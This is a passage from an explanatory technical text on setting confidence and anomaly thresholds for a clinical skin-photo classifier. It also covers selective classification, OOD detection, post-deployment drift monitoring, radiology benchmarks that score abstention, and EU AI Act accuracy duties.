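2. If the anomaly score is acceptable but the confidence is below a second threshold, also send it to a dermatologist. Otherwise, give the patient the classifier's answer.

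The anomaly check comes first because even a corrected confidence is only reliable for the clinic's five conditions.

If the dermatologists can take on an extra 5% of ordinary cases, the anomaly threshold is the score that 50 of the 1,000 held-out photographs exceed. Choosing it by weighing the harm of each kind of error would require knowing how many OOD photographs will arrive, which the clinic can only guess. The confidence threshold is easier to set that way.

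### From costs to a confidence threshold

Suppose a dermatologist's review costs 1 unit, a wrong automatic answer costs 20, and a right one costs nothing. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it automatically has an expected cost of $20(1-p)$. This is cheaper than a review when

$$20(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.95.$$

If a review costs $r$ and an error costs $e$, the classifier should answer when its probability $p$ of being correct is greater than $1 - r/e$. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the threshold is 95%. If patients had to travel to another town for a review and its cost rose to 3, the threshold would fall to 85%. If a review still cost 1 but an error cost 100, the threshold would rise to 99%.

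The calculation assumes that dermatologists are always right. If they are wrong 4% of the time, the expected loss from a review is $1 + 0.04 \times 20 = 1.8$, and the threshold falls to 91%.

It also assumes all errors are equally bad. Suppose that telling a melanoma patient they have a common mole costs 200, and any other error still costs 20. The model gives a photograph 96% for mole, 2% for melanoma and 2% for the other conditions combined. Answering "mole" has an expected cost of $0.02 \times 200 + 0.02 \times 20 = 4.4$, so a dermatologist should see the photograph even though the confidence is above 95%.

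### What miscalibration costs

Before its developers corrected it, the skin classifier was right on only 84% of the photographs it classified with 95% confidence. Each automatic answer at that level had an expected cost of $0.16 \times 20 = 3.2$, but the clinic believed the cost was 1. On 1,000 such photographs, the clinic would expect to lose 3,200 units by using the automatic answers, compared with 1,000 if a dermatologist reviewed them all.

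Temperature scaling lowers the confidence on these photographs to 84%, so the rule sends them all to a dermatologist. That prevents the loss but doesn't make the classifier more useful on them.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) applies a rule based on the penalty for errors to language models that take the MIR, a Spanish medical exam. A wrong answer loses marks but a blank doesn't, and the break-even point for answering is a 25% chance of being right. Each question has four options, so the highest probability is always at least 25%. A model that compared its raw confidence with the break-even point would therefore never leave a blank.

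The paper instead estimates the chance of being right from past accuracy. It sorts a model's answers on seven other exams by confidence, divides them into ten equal groups, and measures the accuracy of each group. It then assigns each new answer the accuracy of the group its confidence falls into. The clinic could do the same with its held-out photographs, leaving the confidences uncorrected and looking for the confidence level above which the measured accuracy exceeds 95%.

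### Selective classification and the risk-coverage curve

*Selective classification* means letting a classifier answer some inputs and pass the rest to a person or a fallback. The share it answers is the *coverage*, and the average loss on those answers is the *selective risk*. If every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among answered inputs. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

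Here is an invented curve for 1,000 test photographs of the five known conditions, in order of confidence. The total cost uses the original prices of 1 for a review and 20 for an error:

| Photographs answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Photographs reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 600 | 680 |
| 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 | 640 |
| 800 | 50 | 6.3% | 200 | 1,200 |
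| 1,000 | 160 | 16.0% | 0 | 3,200 |

The best choice in the table is to answer 600 photographs. The 200 added in that row have an error rate of 4%, so each costs 0.8 on average, slightly less than a review. The next 200 have an error rate of 19% and would cost 3.8 each.

A common alternative is to set a target, such as 95% accuracy on the accepted photographs, and answer as many as possible while meeting it. If the errors are spread evenly within each group, the classifier could answer about 729 photographs with a 5% error rate. The total cost would then be 1,000, the same as reviewing everything, because the later photographs would lose all the money saved on the early ones. The cost rule avoids this by requiring each accepted answer to have at least a 95% chance of being right, instead of requiring 95% accuracy across all accepted answers.

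There is often little data near the threshold. With 8 errors in 200 photographs, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 2% to 8% for the error rate, so the expected loss from an automatic answer in that group might be from 0.4 to 1.5 units. The clinic could start by answering only the first 400 and lower the threshold when it has more data.

### Testing both thresholds on mixed data

A curve drawn only from ID photographs leaves out unfamiliar (OOD) ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines a test that includes both, with a share $\alpha$ of the inputs ID and the rest OOD. The loss is 0 for an accepted correct answer, $\beta$ for an accepted error on an ID input, and $1-\beta$ for any accepted OOD input. Selective risk is the average loss over all accepted inputs.

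Developers can choose $\beta$ according to which mistake is worse, but nobody controls $\alpha$, and developers usually know little about it. They should therefore repeat the calculation for several values of $\alpha$.

As in failure detection, the system should reject the classifier's own errors as well as OOD images. Xia and Bouganis measured how well several scores do both with a ResNet-50 that they trained on 200 of ImageNet's classes and that got 19% of familiar images wrong. Each threshold accepts 95% of its right answers:

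| Score | Errors on familiar images accepted | OOD images accepted, mean of nine sets | OOD images accepted, most similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% |
| SIRC | 54.0% | 30.1% | 58.9% |

Energy is better than MSP at rejecting OOD images on average across the OOD sets, but much worse at rejecting the classifier's errors on familiar images. For every 1,000 familiar images, it accepts about 34 more errors than MSP. Based on these averages, energy would accept fewer wrong answers in total only if the classifier received more than about 420 OOD images for every 1,000 familiar ones. Energy is also worse than MSP at rejecting images from the OOD set whose classes most resemble the familiar ones.

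SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis propose, combines a softmax score $S_1$ with a second score $S_2$ computed from the features:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

Higher values of $C$ mean that the system should accept the input. $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible softmax score, $a$ is three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of familiar images, and $b$ is 1 divided by that standard deviation. For an ordinary image, the exponential term is close to zero, so $C$ depends almost entirely on $S_1$. The term grows quickly when $S_2$ is unusually low.

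For example, suppose $S_1$ is the confidence, and a photograph has a confidence of 95%. If its $S_2$ is average, $C$ is $-0.05 \times 1.05$, or about −0.05. If its $S_2$ is five standard deviations below average, $C$ is $-0.05 \times 8.39$, or about −0.42, and the photograph ranks about the same as one with 60% confidence and an average $S_2$. The version in the table uses the entropy of the probabilities as $S_1$ instead of the confidence. Its $S_2$ measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary.

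Plain MSP did better than SIRC when errors on familiar images made up nearly all of the risk. The clinic could try replacing the two-step rule with a single threshold on the SIRC score, or keep two steps and use a feature score for the first and corrected confidence for the second.

Developers who keep two thresholds need to run every test photograph through both in order, because multiplying the separate miss rates is only valid if the misses are independent. For example, if the anomaly threshold misses 30% of impetigo photographs and the confidence threshold misses 40%, then 12% would get an automatic answer if the misses were independent. The figure would be 30% if the confidence threshold also missed every photograph that the anomaly threshold missed.

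Suppose the clinic runs the full test and gets these results:

| Test photographs | Flagged as anomalous | Reviewed for low confidence | Answered automatically | Wrong automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of known conditions | 50 | 370 | 580 | 11 |
| 150 of impetigo | 105 | 18 | 27 | 27 |

On average, a photograph of a known condition costs $0.011 \times 20 + 0.42 = 0.64$ units, and one of impetigo costs $0.18 \times 20 + 0.82 = 4.42$. If a share $\pi$ of the clinic's photographs shows unfamiliar diseases and these behave like impetigo, the average cost is

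$$0.64(1-\pi) + 4.42\pi = 0.64 + 3.78\pi.$$

Reviewing everything costs 1 per photograph, so the classifier saves money if $\pi$ is below about 9.5%. At 1%, using the classifier costs 0.68 per photograph. But if a wrong answer on an unfamiliar disease cost 100, the break-even share would be 2%. The clinic should repeat the calculation with the upper end of the interval for the impetigo miss rate, and with a disease that is harder to detect.

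Even a large saving may not justify deployment. In this example, the rule still sends 42% of ordinary photographs to a dermatologist, so the clinic needs enough dermatologists to review them.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease has been tested in practice. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used it. The fieldwork, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, built on a partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system was probably a fine-tuned classifier, because Google's first published network for the disease, from 2016, started from ImageNet weights.

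The system reportedly rejected about a fifth of the images as unsuitable for grading. When an image is rejected, the clinic must find someone to examine the patient, whether the rejection comes from an image-quality check, as it did here, or from an anomaly score. Beede and colleagues found that conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance and the nurses' work. In the usual fallback, a nurse assessed the images before an ophthalmologist reviewed them, and Beede and colleagues report that nurses differed in how well they could do this.

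An earlier test couldn't have revealed the problem because it used only gradable images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) validated an algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. Its results apply only to images that pass the quality check, and a clinic also needs to know how many of its images will fail.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed patients through screening from December 2018 to March 2020. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The programme referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. This figure therefore measures the total demand on specialists rather than the system's uncertainty. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so a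 clinic that used the system without this check would be deploying a setup the study didn't test.

People who review cases also need useful information about the system's performance. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI system performs. Showing participants how the system had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the system was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy didn't help. The clinic could show its dermatologists each suggested diagnosis together with how often the classifier was right on similar past photographs.

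### Scoring "I don't know" in radiology

A benchmark can also score declining to answer above a confident wrong answer. RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests 16 models on 200 radiology cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model either rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know", which earns no points. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, and a wrong answer at high confidence loses the same number.

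Radiologists had a combined score of 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but had a lower combined score. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more cases. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

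The tested systems are chatbots and other models that combine vision and language, and some were trained on medical data. The results show that this training doesn't ensure that a model will decline when it should. However, the clinic can't use them to predict how a fine-tuned classifier would perform, because none of the tested systems is a classifier with a fixed list of labels and their ratings aren't softmax probabilities.

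The scoring rule also implies a threshold of 50%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and can gain or lose $g$ points, its expected score is $pg - (1-p)g = g(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 50%. A model that follows this rule would answer at 60%, where the skin clinic would want a review. If gains and losses match at every level of confidence, the best strategy is to state the highest confidence for every answer that is more likely right than wrong. The score would then reward a model for declining when its answer is probably wrong, but not for distinguishing 60% from 99%.

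The models are improving quickly at the diagnoses themselves. Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025) introduced the first version of the test in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, and the best model initially got about 30% of cases right on it. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported 51% for Gemini, 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists. A threshold chosen for one model may be badly wrong for its successor, so developers should set it again after every update.

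### Models that fail in a new place

Test results from one site may be a poor guide to performance at another. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a Perspective in *PLOS Biology*, cites a network that identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras. It was trained on more than 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on images like its training data, but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region.

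At an accuracy of 36%, an automatic answer would cost an average of 12.8 units at the skin clinic's prices. Good thresholds might have stopped most of the wrong answers, but we can't tell because the article reports no confidence figures. The article also doesn't state whether the network was fine-tuned. Calibration often gets worse under shift, so a clinic shouldn't count on low confidence to reveal such a failure.

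O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that the only true evaluation for a deployment is a test on data from that deployment. They also want papers to link to tools that let readers run a model on their own labelled images. The skin clinic could go further and run the classifier silently for a few weeks on every photograph that patients send, while dermatologists still give all the answers. Then the developers could apply both thresholds to the stored scores and count how many photographs the classifier would have answered and how many of those answers the dermatologists disagreed with.

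### Monitoring after release

Cameras, patients and diseases change, so the clinic has to keep checking the model. A simple first check is to track the weekly share of photographs above the anomaly threshold. With 500 photographs a week and a threshold that normally flags 5% of them, the clinic should expect about 25 alarms a week, with a standard deviation of about 5. A week with 45 alarms would be a good reason to look for a cause.

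But we can't tell from the count whether accuracy has fallen. Patients may have bought better phones, which changes the pictures without causing errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called CALD, which is designed to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, without needing labels for the new data.

CALD monitors *prior-fitted networks*, which make predictions from tables of data. Such a network takes a labelled table and some new rows as one input and predicts the new labels without changing its parameters, so it isn't a fine-tuned classifier. The monitor does use fine-tuning, but only as a test:

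1. Set aside some labelled familiar examples, called anchors, and take a batch of new examples without labels.
2. Briefly fine-tune the network's last part to keep its answers on the anchors right while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the batch.
3. Record the loss on the anchors, then discard the changes.
4. Do the same with many batches of familiar data to learn what losses are normal.
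5. Raise an alarm if the new batch's loss is lower than all but the lowest 5% of the familiar ones.

If the batch is familiar, the two goals conflict, because contradicting good predictions on similar examples also makes the answers on the anchors worse. If the batch is very different, the network's predictions on it can change with little effect on the anchors, so the loss on the anchors ends up lower.

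With $K$ familiar batches and an alarm level of 5%, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed is at most $0.05 + 1/(K+1)$. The experiments used $K = 50$, which gives a limit of about 7%, or up to about four false alarms a year on average from a weekly test. The guarantee holds only if developers fix all the settings in advance, so it doesn't cover the main results, for which Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate partly using known OOD data.

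The evaluation of CALD covered 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the better of two networks for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% on the seventh. Detection depended heavily on the choice of network. On tissue slides from a new hospital, it was 100% with one network and 19% with the other.

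CALD was less reliable at avoiding false alarms on harmless shifts. On bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, it raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. A monitor based on plain confidence (MSP) matched CALD with its better network on the seven harmful shifts, where each caught 95% of batches on average. On the seven harmless shifts, the MSP monitor correctly raised no alarm 45% of the time, compared with 57% for CALD.

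Nguyen and colleagues explain that no monitor of this kind can be perfect, because accuracy falls only if more inputs move into the region where the network makes mistakes, while the anchor loss responds to movement anywhere. They also exclude from CALD's scope new classes, changes in how common each class is, and changes in the correct label for a given input. The test is therefore not designed to detect an outbreak of impetigo.

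The clinic still needs labels, which dermatologists could provide by reviewing 100 randomly chosen photographs each month from those the classifier handled automatically. If the classifier's error rate rose from 2% to 4%, they would find about four errors instead of two, too small a difference to notice in one month. Over six months, they would expect to find 24 errors instead of 12. The audit would detect a collapse in accuracy quickly but a slow decline only gradually, so the clinic should track both the monthly count and a running total.

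### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must include the systems' levels of accuracy and the metrics that providers used to measure them. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers can achieve through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans.

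The article does not mention calibration or anomaly detection, and it sets no numerical minimum for accuracy. For accuracy, a provider could report only test accuracy, which would not reveal overconfidence or missed diseases. Calibration and anomaly detection could still support a claim that a system is robust, and sending doubtful cases to a person could be part of a fail-safe plan.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

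### What a test report should state

A buyer or regulator should be able to recalculate the decision with different costs. For that, a test report should state:

- the exact version of the network, its pre-training data as far as anyone knows it, and which parameters the developers fine-tuned
- where each set of test data came from, its size, and which data the developers used to choose the detector, temperature and thresholds
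- accuracy, RMS calibration error and Brier score after correction, with separate results for dangerous classes and for groups of patients
- the share of each OOD set that the detector misses at the chosen threshold, with its sampling error
- both thresholds, the costs behind them, and the resulting coverage and error rate on mixtures with several shares of OOD inputs
- who reviews the rejected cases, how many they can handle, and how often they are wrong
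- what the developers will monitor after release, and which results would make them withdraw the system
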